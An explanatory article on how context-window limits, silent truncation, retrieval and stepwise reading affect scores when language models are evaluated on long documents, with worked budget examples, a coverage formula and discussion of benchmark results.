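# Evaluating language models on documents longer than they can read

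## What reaches the model when a document is too long

People use language models to answer questions about documents, summarise them and extract facts from them. To measure how well the models do this, evaluators collect documents, write questions with known answers, give the model the documents and questions, and report the share it answers correctly. The documents of most practical interest are often long, such as a patient's record over many years or a contract with all its schedules.

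A model can work only on the text in its input, which may not include all of a long document. How evaluators make the document fit can change the score as much as the choice of model, though readers usually take the score as a measure of how well the model understood the documents.

### Tokens and the context window

Models process text in tokens. A token may be a single character, a whole word or a piece of a longer word. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, one token in its Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words.

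The rule does not carry over exactly to other models, because developers split text into tokens in different ways. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens is about 750,000 words on its older Claude models and about 555,000 on those that use the splitting method it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7. A report that came to 300,000 tokens under the old method therefore comes to about 405,000 under the new one. Two models that each receive "the first 100,000 tokens" of a contract may well receive different amounts of it.

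The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, meaning a request and its response combined. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists the inputs that count towards this limit: the developer's standing instructions, all earlier messages, documents, images, search results and the descriptions of any tools the model may use. The response counts too, as does the intermediate reasoning that many current models write before they answer. What a model learned in training takes up no room in the window, so it can sometimes answer a question about a document it never received.

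### The budget for the document

Since the window has to hold all of this, the document gets what is left over:

room for the document = context window − instructions − question − reserved output

Take an annual report of 300,000 tokens and a model with a window of 200,000. Suppose the instructions take 3,000 tokens and the question 1,000, and the developer reserves 16,000 for the answer:

200,000 − 3,000 − 1,000 − 16,000 = 180,000

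Three-fifths of the report fits, which leaves out 120,000 tokens, or between 72,000 and 96,000 words by Google's rule of thumb. In a conversation, earlier turns also take up room in the context window, leaving less for the report.

The reserve is easy to set too low, because reasoning counts as output even when the answer is one word. In a test with very short answers, Arjmandi (*Distractor-Aware Truncation*, 2026) allowed the Claude models 256 tokens of output, but raised the cap to 2,048 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose reasoning counted toward it. A cautious developer might reserve 64,000 tokens, the maximum output of several older Claude models, which would leave room for only 132,000 tokens of the annual report, or 44% of it.

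If a developer reserves too little space for the output, the answer can be cut off even though the model receives the whole document. Recent Claude models, for example, accept a request even if the input and the permitted output together exceed the window, and they stop generating when the window is full. OpenAI fixes the split in advance. Its reference page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 may be input. The remaining 128,000 tokens equal the model's maximum output.

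### Why million-token windows do not settle the matter

By late 2026, a window of 200,000 tokens is small. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all four current Claude models, from Fable 5.2 down to the inexpensive Haiku 5.5. Google made its most capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, generally available in October 2026. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, lists a window of one million tokens for the Gemini family, again shared between input and output. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give the same figure for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. The 300,000-token report fits easily into any of these windows.

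An analyst might want to compare five such reports, but they do not fit in the context window together. Google equates a million tokens with about 1,500 pages, and the file of a large lawsuit can easily be longer. Anthropic's developer interface also limits each request to 600 PDF pages (100 for models with the 200,000-token window), so a 700-page filing has to go in as plain text or in parts, however few tokens it contains.

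Price also gives developers a reason to leave out most of a document, even when all of it would fit. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens, so an input of 270,000 tokens costs $2.70 and one of 300,000 costs $6. A thousand separate questions about the annual report would cost $6,000 for input alone, though a developer who stores the processed text between requests pays a tenth of the input price for each reuse. Anthropic adds no surcharge for length, and 300,000 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1.20. Searching the report first and passing on only 10,000 tokens costs 10 cents per question on GPT-6 Astra.

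A product may also have a smaller window than the model it runs on. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 4.6 offers up to a million tokens in the programming tool Claude Code, 500,000 in the chat product and 200,000 in Cowork, a product for office tasks. If researchers report only that they used Claude Opus 4.6, readers can't tell which of these windows applied. As of April 2026, Google's Gemini app had a window of 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest paid plan and a million on the two higher ones. Published limits can also be wrong. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a user reported that the interface refused any input above 131,072 tokens, although the documentation gave a limit of 1,048,576.

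Finally, many organisations are not allowed to send confidential records to an outside company, so they run smaller models on their own machines. One candidate is Google's Gemma 4 26B, which has a context window of 262,144 tokens according to Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*. Long inputs need a lot of memory, so the practical limit on local hardware may be lower still.

As in the worked example, we set aside 20,000 tokens for the instructions, question and answer. These windows then leave the following room for the annual report. For simplicity, we assume throughout that the report is 300,000 tokens long.

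| Model or product | Window in tokens | Share of the report that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 1,000,000 | all |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in chat | 500,000 | all |
| Gemma 4 26B | 262,144 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 200,000 | 60% |
| Gemini app, cheapest paid plan | 128,000 | 36% |
| Gemini app, no paid plan | 32,000 | 4% |

Even when a document fits in the context window, the model may not use all of it well. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows. A model's effective context length, the input length up to which it keeps a stated level of accuracy on a stated task, may therefore be much shorter than its window.

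### Refuse, cut, select, or read in steps

A system can refuse a document that is larger than its budget. Anthropic's developer interface, for example, returns the error "prompt is too long" and no answer when the input alone exceeds the context window. Researchers can easily tell this error from a wrong answer, but it can still distort an evaluation if they drop every refused document, because they then score the model only on the shorter ones.

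Truncation keeps a fixed number of tokens and discards the rest, regardless of content. A program may drop the beginning, middle or end of the document. If it keeps the first 180,000 tokens of the annual report, it will probably keep the description of the business but lose many of the notes to the accounts. If it removes the middle instead, it keeps 90,000 tokens from each end. Chat products sometimes drop the oldest text as the conversation grows, so a contract pasted in at the start is lost first. Truncation is often silent, meaning that neither the user nor the reader of the score learns that text was cut.

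Instead of cutting the document blindly, a system can use retrieval. It splits the document into chunks, searches for those that look relevant to the question, and passes only them to the model. Claude's Projects feature, which lets a user attach a collection of files, works this way. The input then changes with each question, and a poor search can leave out the answer, just as cutting the document can.

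In stepwise reading, the system spreads the document over several calls. It may feed the model one chunk at a time, carry notes forward and ask for the final answer from the notes. Anthropic offers a related method for long conversations, called compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation nears the limit of the window. The model may read every page at some point, but the last call may contain only the summary. The model then can't use a figure that the summary omits unless the system can go back to the original. Products mix these methods. In Cowork, Claude Sonnet 5 has a window of a million tokens, but the system summarizes the conversation at 500,000.

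### Document, shown text and evidence

Understanding what a score measures requires distinguishing three sets of text. The document is the whole file. The shown text is the part of the document that was in the model's input. If the model reads in steps, the shown text has to be recorded separately for each call. The evidence is the set of passages needed to answer a particular question.

Arjmandi defines evidence (his word is "signal") more strictly, as a subset of the text that is sufficient to determine the right answer and contains no superfluous passages. There may be more than one such subset. If a contract states the same deadline in two places, the shown text needs to include only one of them. The size of the evidence depends on the question. It may be one line for "who signed the contract?", but for "how many of the company's subsidiaries made a loss?" it is every entry on every subsidiary,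 so almost any cut will remove some of it.

A model might be asked how many days' notice a buyer must give to end a 300-page supply agreement without cause. Clause 14 lets the buyer end the agreement on the notice stated in Schedule 6. Schedule 6, near the last page, sets that notice at 90 days. The evidence for the answer consists of both passages. Clause 9 sets a different period, 30 days, for objecting to a price increase.

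Suppose the system keeps only the first 200 pages, so the model receives clause 14 but not Schedule 6. The model answers "30 days", taking the figure from clause 9. The grader marks the answer wrong, but the model never received the evidence it needed. If the model had replied that the schedule was missing, it would have been correct for the text it received, but a grader with only "90 days" on the answer sheet would have marked that wrong too.

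Now suppose the input contained the whole agreement and the model still answered "30 days". The answer gets the same mark, but this time the model had the evidence and did not use it, so a larger window would not help.

The model may also give the right answer, "90 days", when Schedule 6 is missing from the input. It may have guessed well because 90 days is common in agreements of this kind, or the agreement may be public and have been in the training data. The grader still records a success. The model can guess or recall the answer even when the schedule is in the input. The answer alone doesn't reveal this, so an evaluator would have to remove the schedule, or change the figure in it, and ask again.

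Arjmandi's experiments show how much these cases can differ. He used BABILong, a test that scatters simple sentences about who went where and who carried what through the prose of old books and then asks about them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.921 out of 1 with the full texts, 0.308 when he removed the middle of each text to leave a quarter, and 0.950 when he shortened the texts to a quarter but kept every relevant sentence. The model and nominal length were the same, so the drop came from evidence the model was never shown. Removing the middle kept all the relevant sentences in fewer than 1% of cases.

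The score of 0.308 after the blind cut is partly luck, because the sentences mention only six places and a guess among them will be right about one time in six. But not all of it is luck, since the one sentence a question depends on may have survived near the end.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, scored only 0.196 with the full text in its input, so missing evidence cannot explain the low score. Its score rose to 0.279 when Arjmandi removed most of the irrelevant prose and kept the evidence, which suggests that the model failed at least partly because it didn't use evidence it had been given. Some of the remaining failures may be due to wording, because the grader accepted only an exact match on the first line of the answer.

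A single accuracy percentage doesn't show whether a model lacked the evidence or failed to use it. Two systems could each answer 60 of 100 contract questions correctly for different reasons. Suppose the first had the evidence in its input for all 100 questions and failed to use it on 40. The second had the evidence for only 60, answered 54 of those correctly, and guessed 6 of the other 40 correctly. The first system needs a better model, while the second already has a good one and needs to get more of the contract into its input.

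## Silent truncation and what it does to a score

An evaluator can tell these two systems apart only by checking what text each of them received. This takes some work because a document passes through several programs before it reaches the model, and any of them may shorten it. The evaluator's code, a software library, and the server that runs the model may each cut the text to a different limit. Some programs return an error when the text is too long. Others only log a warning, or cut the text without notice.

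### Model interfaces

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its developer interface, describes a setting called "truncation". It is off by default, so a request that exceeds the context window fails with an error. If a developer sets it to "auto", the interface drops items, usually whole messages, from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. According to OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, an older description of the same setting, "auto" drops items from the middle instead. Two evaluations that report using "auto" may therefore have cut different text.

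The setting may also cut text that would have fit. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that GPT-5.2 counted only about 72,000 tokens of a 100,000-token input, although the model accepts up to 272,000. A second developer reproduced the problem with a longer text. The interface counted 136,958 tokens with the setting off and 72,002 with "auto", so "auto" cut 47% of the input without returning an error.

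The second developer then split a 700,000-character text into two messages. When the messages were 400,000 and 300,000 characters long, the token count fell by 5,949, which is what the longer message would lose if the interface cut it to 72,002 tokens. When both were 350,000 characters long, the count did not fall. The limit seemed to apply to each message separately, so ordinary conversations would rarely reach it, but an evaluation that sends a whole document as one message easily could. The developers compared token counts and did not ask the model about the missing text. One of them pointed out that the count might be wrong.

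Claude models from 4.5 onward can fill their context window partway through an answer. Anthropic's API then returns the stop reason "model_context_window_exceeded", and an evaluator who doesn't record it may mark a cut-off answer as wrong. With older models, the API returns an error before the model starts answering.

Cohere, another model developer, has offered interfaces that truncate overlong inputs by default. An older text-generation interface, documented in Cohere's *Generate with Streaming*, lets users choose to discard the start of an overlong input, discard the end, or get an error. The default is to discard the end. Cohere's chat interface has an "AUTO" setting that works more like retrieval. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* explains that this setting splits the documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the rest fits. It returns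 an error only if the last few messages and a single document are still too long together.

Software between the evaluator and the interface can add its own limit. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, includes a component that by default keeps only the last 2,048 tokens of its input. It would keep only the last 0.7% of our 300,000-token annual report.

### Local servers

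Organisations that keep their records in-house often run models with a program such as Ollama. The window in use may then differ greatly from the model's published window. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default is 4,000 tokens on a machine with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, 32,000 with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. Two hospitals could install the same model with the same command, and the one with less graphics memory could be testing it on the equivalent of a few pages.

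Ollama's *api* (2025) lists two options for handling long inputs. "Truncate" shortens the chat history when the prompt exceeds the limit, and "shift" moves the window along when it fills up, instead of having the server return an error. A reference page hosted by Mintlify lists both as on by default, so a user who keeps the defaults and sends an overlong prompt gets an answer to a shortened version of it.

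A user described such a case in October 2025 in the GitHub discussion *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*. The user had set a limit of 8,192 tokens in RAGFlow, a document search program, but RAGFlow apparently did not pass the setting to Ollama, which still ran with a limit of 4,096. A prompt of 4,339 tokens therefore lost 243. This was under 6% of the prompt, but according to the user it included the instruction, and the model began to make things up. The server logged a warning about the truncation, but anyone who saw only the answers would probably have blamed the model.

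Ollama's response includes a count of the prompt tokens it processed. An evaluator can detect truncation by comparing that count with the number of tokens sent. The same check exposed the truncation in OpenAI's interface.

### Uploaded files and agents' tools

A chat product may accept a file much larger than the model can take in. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* gives a limit of two million tokens for a text file. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, puts text from the beginning of a single document into the model's input until it reaches a limit, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. It sends the rest to a search index and retrieves chunks from there when the user asks a question.

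A user in the forum thread *Knowledge file upload limitations* quoted the help page as setting that limit at 110,000 tokens, though OpenAI may have changed it since. At 110,000, the model would always receive the first 37% of the annual report, but it would receive anything from the notes to the accounts only if the search found it. An analyst who tested the product with a few questions about the opening pages would therefore overestimate it.

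Text can also go missing when a model works as an agent, taking steps and calling tools. An agent may read a file by running a command that prints its contents, and the tool may return only part of the output. OpenAI's shell tool, for example, has a setting for the maximum number of characters to capture. Its result shows whether the command finished or timed out, but a command can finish normally even when the captured text is incomplete. The agent could print the rest with a second command, or it might answer from the partial text. To know what text the agent saw, an evaluator has to keep everything the tools returned. The shell tool's result includes the character limit, so a simple script can flag each output that reaches it.

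Retrieval systems can lose text in one more place, inside the embedding models that compare chunks with the question.

### Cutting the start, the middle or the end

The side that a program cuts determines which questions become unanswerable, and this depends on how people arrange documents of that kind.

| Part removed | Documents it harms most | Documents it harms less |
|---|---|---|
| Start | contracts and statutes that define their terms first | patient records in date order, for questions about current treatment |
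| Middle | contracts whose main duties stand between the definitions and the schedules | research papers with an abstract and a conclusion |
| End | contracts with schedules; court opinions that close with the ruling | news articles, which put the main facts first |

The order of a document determines what truncation removes. Cutting the end of a patient record removes old history if the hospital's software prints the newest entry first, but it removes the current medication if the software prints the oldest first. A researcher who pools records from two hospitals that order them differently could get different scores for each, even if the model and the patients were the same.

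A program that cuts the whole prompt, not just the document, can also remove the instructions. Cutting the start removes a question placed before the document, and cutting the end removes one placed after it. Cutting the middle avoids both problems, which may be one reason benchmark developers like it, but it joins two passages that were far apart. In the supply agreement from the previous section, a heading from the main clauses could end up directly above a table from a schedule, and the model might read the two together. Inserting a note such as "text omitted here" takes only a few tokens and gives the model a reason to answer that something is missing.

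### What benchmarks do

Benchmark developers have to truncate documents deliberately because they run models with different context windows on the same texts. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on tasks from German public administration. When a document was too long, the benchmark's code removed text from the end of the document and left the instructions whole. It reserved 512 tokens for the output on the smallest windows, 1,024 on windows of at least 4,096 tokens, 2,048 on windows of at least 32,000, and 8,192 for reasoning models.

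Dalerci and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises models with short windows. They decided against splitting the documents and reading them in steps because they wanted to measure the models themselves, and they note that most modern models have room for very long documents. This is true of most models on their list, but the windows range from 2,000 to 256,000 tokens. One task asks for comprehensive summaries of European laws that average about 13,700 words. EuroLLM 9B has a window of 4,000 tokens, which leaves about 3,000 for the instructions and the law. That is less than a quarter of an average law, even if every German word took only one token, so the model has to summarise chapters it never received. EuroLLM 22B has a window of 32,000 tokens and can probably take in the whole text. Any difference between the two on this task reflects their windows as well as their ability to summarise.

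LongBench and LongBench v2, two widely used long-text benchmarks, keep the beginning and end of an overlong input and remove the middle. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule and publishes the limit for each model. It tests 46 models on 1,500 samples in English and Chinese, divided equally among six lengths from about 8,000 to about 256,000 tokens. The limit is generally the model's context window minus the space reserved for output. Models with a window of 128,000 tokens received at most 120,000, most of those with 256,000 received up to 224,000, and Gemini 2.5 Pro received up to a million. A sample of exactly 256,000 tokens therefore lost 53% of its text at the 120,000 limit, 12.5% at the 224,000 limit and nothing at the million-token limit.

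For three models, Chen and colleagues set the limit well below what the window allowed. One reason was that reasoning took up more output than they had reserved. MiniMax-M2, for example, went far beyond 8,000 output tokens in 538 of 4,500 runs, so they cut its input to 120,000 tokens to leave 32,000 for the answer. The other reason came from a test of GLM-4.6, a Chinese model with a stated window of 198,000 tokens. They ran it without reasoning at two limits and got these scores out of 100:

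| Input limit | 8k samples | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000 tokens | 53.74 | 50.76 | 51.93 | 45.60 | 37.73 | 2.55 |
| 120,000 tokens | 53.98 | 49.88 | 52.26 | 46.18 | 38.68 | 34.14 |

In the four shortest groups, neither limit removed any text, so the differences of up to 0.9 points are ordinary variation between runs. In the longest group, the model scored 34.14 with the lower limit and almost nothing with the higher one, even though the higher limit let it receive much more of each document. Chen and colleagues report that the model's outputs became unstable near 190,000 tokens, and conclude that its effective context length is far shorter than its window.

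The six groups are of equal size, so the overall score is their plain average. It is 40.4 with the higher input limit and 45.9 with the lower. Among the published scores without reasoning, 40.4 would put GLM-4.6 next to Qwen3-32B (40.28), and 45.9 would put it just behind GPT-4o (46.67). Readers who saw only the overall score could not have known that the input limit accounted for more than five points.

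### Separating coverage from accuracy

A short formula shows how cutting enters a score. Let c be the evidence coverage, the share of questions for which all the evidence was in the shown text. Let p1 be the model's accuracy on those questions and p0 its accuracy on the others. Out of N questions, the model has the evidence for c × N and answers c × N × p1 of them correctly. It lacks some or all of the evidence for (1 − c) × N, and gets (1 − c) × N × p0 of those right anyway. Adding the two and dividing by N gives:

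score = c × p1 + (1 − c) × p0

Suppose a model scores 58% on 100 multiple-choice questions about contracts. The evidence survived the cut for 60 of them, so c = 0.6. Each question has four options, and the model guesses when the evidence is missing, so p0 = 0.25. It then gets 10 of the 40 uncovered questions right by luck. The other 48 correct answers must come from the 60 covered questions:

p1 = (0.58 − 0.4 × 0.25) / 0.6 = 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.80

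When the model had the evidence, it answered 80% correctly, 22 points more than the published score.

This result depends heavily on p0. If the model got only 5% of the uncovered questions right, perhaps because it usually replied that the text was missing, p1 would be 93%. If it got 45% right because it knew many of the contracts from training, p1 would be 67%. A reader who knows c but not p0 can conclude only that p1 lies between 30% and 97%.

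The no-document baseline, the score a model reaches with the question alone, is a reasonable first estimate of p0, but it can be too low or too high. The truncated text may still contain part of the evidence or a useful hint, which raises p0, or something misleading, like the 30-day period in clause 9 of the supply agreement, which lowers it. Arjmandi's middle cut is an extreme case because it almost always removed some of the evidence, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.308 was almost entirely p0.

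Evaluators who have marked where the evidence for each question stands don't need to estimate anything. They can check which passages survived the cut, which gives c, and count the correct answers in each group. Without such marks, c can still be estimated roughly. If a cut keeps a share s of a document and a question needs k passages that stand at random, independent places, then

c = s^k

If evidence were scattered at random, keeping 60% of the text would give coverage of 60% for questions that need one passage, 36% for those that need two and 22% for those that need three. Real evidence is not scattered at random, as the table of cuts shows, but a cut still lowers coverage more for questions that need more passages. Of the 25 types of task in LongBench Pro, 14 require evidence from across the whole document, so their coverage is close to zero after any large cut. Models can still earn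 points on them because some tasks are multiple choice and others give partial credit.

p1 may differ from the score the model would reach with the whole document. The questions whose evidence survived may be easier than the rest, for instance if the opening pages of a report use simpler language than its notes. Accuracy may also fall as the input grows, as it does sharply for GLM-4.6.

### Two models with different windows

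Suppose an evaluator runs the same contract questions on two models. Model A has the smaller window and the figures from the example above. Model B can fit every full contract in its window, but answers only 70% of questions correctly when it has the evidence.

| Model and input | Coverage | Accuracy with evidence | Accuracy without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cut contracts | 0.6 | 80% | 25% | 58% |
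| B, full contracts | 1.0 | 70% | – | 70% |
| B, same cut contracts as A | 0.6 | 70% | 25% | 52% |

Model B leads by 12 points in the first comparison but trails by 6 when both models receive the same text. Both results are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A law firm that wants to paste in whole contracts and can use either model should choose B. A researcher who wants to know which model reads contracts more accurately should prefer A, and so should a firm whose contracts fit within both models' input limits. If the evaluator publishes only the first comparison's scores, 58% and 70%, the researcher and the second firm will draw the wrong conclusion.

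The published results of LongBench Pro include comparisons of this kind. GPT-5 scored 72.61 with a limit of 272,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 67.82 with a limit of 120,000. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost around half the text of the longest samples, while GPT-5 lost little or none. These samples make up a sixth of the test, so the missing text would have to lower DeepSeek-V3.2's score on them by about 29 points to explain the whole gap of 4.79. That seems like a lot, although some samples in the 128,000-token group were also over its limit. Truncation probably explains part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

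Coverage can also matter less than other differences between models. MiniMax-Text-01 received every sample uncut, because its limit was a million tokens, but it scored only 45.00, far below DeepSeek-V3.2, which received much less text.

To compare how well two models read, an evaluator can cut every document to the smaller model's limit or score both models only on questions whose evidence both received. The first method is simple, but it leaves part of the larger window unused, and the evaluator has to allow for the fact that the two models may count tokens differently. The second requires the evidence for each question to be marked, and it leaves out questions whose evidence fits only in the larger window. Publishing the full-window score alongside the result of either method would serve both the law firm and the researcher.

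### What a published evaluation has to state

Readers can detect cutting, and judge roughly what it did, if the evaluators state four things for each model:

- **The limit.** This is the largest number of tokens of the document that the model could receive, after the reserve for output, and whose method of counting tokens applies. The name of the model is not enough, because its window can differ between products and hosts.
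- **The side cut.** Evaluators should also mention whether the cut could reach the instructions and whether a note marked the gap.
- **The share of items cut.** A limit of 120,000 tokens is irrelevant if no document is longer than 50,000.
- **The share of tokens lost.** Cutting a tenth of the documents may remove a page from each or nearly all of their text, so the average loss per cut document is more useful than the loss over the whole collection.

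Papers that test models on patient records differ in how much of this they disclose, though it takes little space. A paper might state that each model received at most 120,000 tokens of a document, by that model's own count, that longer documents had their middle removed, and that this affected 300 of 1,000 documents, which lost 40% of their tokens on average. If each document comes with one question, a reader can then estimate the coverage, c. The 700 uncut documents have full coverage. In the other 300, any given passage has about a 60% chance of remaining, so if every question needs one passage, c is about 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. If every question needs two passages, c falls to about 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.81, and even a model that never misread anything would have to guess on almost a fifth of the test.

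## Whether length itself lowers accuracy

A long input may itself make a model less accurate, even when it contains all the evidence, as apparently happened with GLM-4.6 near the limit of its window. In the formula from the previous section, p1, the accuracy with evidence, would then fall as the model is shown more text. Adding pages would make the input more likely to contain the evidence, but the model would be less likely to use it.

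This trade-off is hard to measure because shortening an input removes irrelevant text that might distract the model, but may also remove evidence. If a model scores lower on contracts after an evaluator cuts them to a quarter of their length, the shorter length may still have helped, but less than the lost evidence hurt.

### Cutting the same texts in two ways

Arjmandi, whose BABILong scores appeared in the first section, separated the two effects by running each test item at 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of its length. He shortened each item in two ways, once by cutting from the middle regardless of where the evidence was, and once by making a cut that kept the evidence.

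Keeping the evidence requires knowing where it is, so he used four synthetic benchmarks. In BABILong (240 items), the sentences about who went where use such a small vocabulary that a simple search pattern finds them all. In GraphWalks (50 items), the model gets a list of the connections in a network and has to find which points can be reached from a starting point in a given number of steps. The evidence is every connection that leads out of a reachable point. In MRCR v2 (50 items), the model gets a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and it has to reproduce the reply to one of those requests. The evidence is the repeated requests and their replies.

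Oolong (110 items) asks which label is most or least common in a list. Every entry counts toward the answer, so there is no irrelevant text to remove, and Arjmandi recalculated the right answer from the entries that remained after each cut.

Every item appears at every length, so he compared each item with itself. He used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether gains and losses balance, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the many comparisons. The table gives the change in score (out of 1) from the full text to a quarter of it. Changes in bold are statistically significant.

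| Benchmark | Model | Blind cut | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | Haiku 4.5 | **−0.138** | **+0.083** |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | **−0.175** | **+0.104** |
| | Opus 4.7 | **−0.433** | +0.008 |
| | GPT-5.5 | **−0.613** | +0.017 |
| GraphWalks | Haiku 4.5 | **−0.352** | +0.083 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | **−0.427** | 0.000 |
| | Opus 4.7 | **−0.407** | −0.041 |
| | GPT-5.5 | **−0.397** | +0.040 |
| MRCR v2 | Haiku 4.5 | −0.088 | +0.198 |
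| | Sonnet 4.6 | **−0.655** | **−0.112** |
| | Opus 4.7 | **−0.565** | −0.060 |

On BABILong, shortening the text raises or lowers Haiku's and Sonnet's scores depending on how it is cut. Both models do better with short inputs, but a researcher who used only the blind cut would conclude the opposite. GPT-5.5 loses the most under the blind cut, mainly because it started with the highest score.

The blind cut often removed evidence needed to answer the question. Even at three-quarters of the length, it kept every relevant sentence in only 7.9% of BABILong items. In GraphWalks, at a quarter of the length, the right answer still followed from the remaining connections in 26% of items. In MRCR v2, the requested reply survived in 26%, 52% and 74% of items at 25%, 50% and 75% of the length, almost exactly as the formula c = s^k predicts for a question that needs one passage.

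These results show that blind cutting is a poor test of length, but they are weaker evidence that short inputs help. The only significant gains are on BABILong, where the median input was about 7,000 tokens. On GraphWalks and MRCR v2, with medians of about 68,000 and 50,000, no gain was significant. Haiku's two full-length runs on the same GraphWalks items gave 0.582 and 0.538, so a gain of a few hundredths on 50 items could be variation between runs. However, the average gain on BABILong understates the benefit for items that could be shortened, because a quarter of the items contain no irrelevant prose for the careful cut to remove.

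Arjmandi attributes the flat results of the two larger models on BABILong to their scores already being near the top of the scale. This fits GPT-5.5, which scored above 0.9, but not Opus, which scored about 0.72. On questions that combine two facts, Opus scored 0.90 without irrelevant prose and 0.40 in texts of 32,000 tokens. When those texts were cut to a quarter of their length with all the facts kept, Opus scored 0.35. Irrelevant prose therefore seems to have lowered Opus's accuracy, and 8,000 tokens may have lowered it as much as 32,000 did. However, each of these scores is based on only 20 items.

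Sonnet's score on MRCR v2 still fell by 0.112 when all the marked evidence remained. Arjmandi suspects that the model also relied on parts of the conversation that his definition of evidence left out. If so, the problem could be worse in a real contract, where no search pattern finds everything relevant to a question.

On Oolong, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the three Claude models under either method. In Arjmandi's figures, removing entries does not lower accuracy once he recalculates the right answers, although he writes that it does however the entries are removed. The models found the most common label about as well in a short list as in a long one. He did not run GPT-5.5 on Oolong or MRCR v2.

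### Conclusions from blind cuts and natural lengths

In *LooGLE v2*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew a conclusion about length only from cutting texts without regard to their content. Their benchmark has 1,934 questions on real court cases, annual reports, game logs and program code, with texts of 16,000 to 2 million tokens. They removed the middle of each text to fit limits between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 16.04 at the lowest limit and 24.16 at the highest. They infer that models use information from the middle of a text, not only from its edges.

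The result shows that, for this model, the benefit of the extra text outweighed any harm from the added length. It doesn't show that length is harmless, because He and colleagues did not measure how much evidence each cut removed. Suppose the text included the evidence for 20% of the questions at the low limit and 60% at the high one, and the model got 10% of the other questions right. If its accuracy with evidence was 40% at the low limit, the score would be 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 16%. If that accuracy fell to 33% at the high limit, the score would still rise by half, to 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 24%.

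The scores are also very low. On four-option questions about the rules of a game, Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.39 with the highest limit. Random guessing would average 25, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating length. He and colleagues asked their finance questions once with the full reports and once with only the necessary figures and formulas. GPT-4.1 scored 70.75 with the full reports and 93.25 without them. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 41.50 to 97.00 and Llama-3.1-8B from 35.00 to 65.50. The paper's text describes a drop in most tasks with the minimal input, but its table shows higher scores in 20 of 21 comparisons.

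DeepSeek-V3 had a 64,000-token window in this test, so much of the longer reports was cut off. GPT-4.1 had a million-token window, so truncation probably explains little of its 22.5-point gap. But with the short version, GPT-4.1 also didn't have to find the right figures in the tables, so the gap combines the effects of searching and of length.

Other researchers leave documents whole and compare short ones with long ones. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) does this because truncation may remove important information. However, most of its short texts are passages of about 1,000 tokens from one dataset, while its long ones are stories of about 95,000 tokens from another. The questions in the second dataset may simply be harder. *CL-bench* (2026) has a similar problem. Most models solve roughly 25–35% of its tasks when the material is under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% when it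 is over 32,000, but long material may also contain more to learn and apply.

### Adding text instead of removing it

An evaluator can avoid both problems by adding irrelevant text to a short question, which leaves the evidence and the question unchanged. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, did this with four tasks: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, short programming exercises, and adding up three numbers from a list of 50. Each input began with the evidence, continued with up to 30,000 tokens of essays, and ended with the question.

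In separate runs, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 97% of the knowledge questions, with and without the essays, but its accuracy on those questions fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. On the sums, its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, while perfect recitation fell only from 100% to 83%. Failure to find the evidence therefore cannot explain most of Llama's loss. The "perfect retrieval" of the title does not hold in every case, since Mistral-7B, the other small open model, lost more in recitation than in accuracy on the longest knowledge questions.

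Du and colleagues then tried to rule out every other explanation. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama lost with 30,000 added tokens of each kind.

| Added text | Sums | Mathematics | Knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays after the evidence | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Blank space after the evidence | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Blank space before the evidence | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
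| Masked text after the evidence | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

Blank space contains almost nothing that could distract a model, and placing it before the evidence keeps the evidence next to the question. Masking goes further by blocking the added tokens from the model's attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens, so that only the distance between evidence and question grows. Accuracy still fell. Du and colleagues suspect that training biases models towards certain positions in the text.

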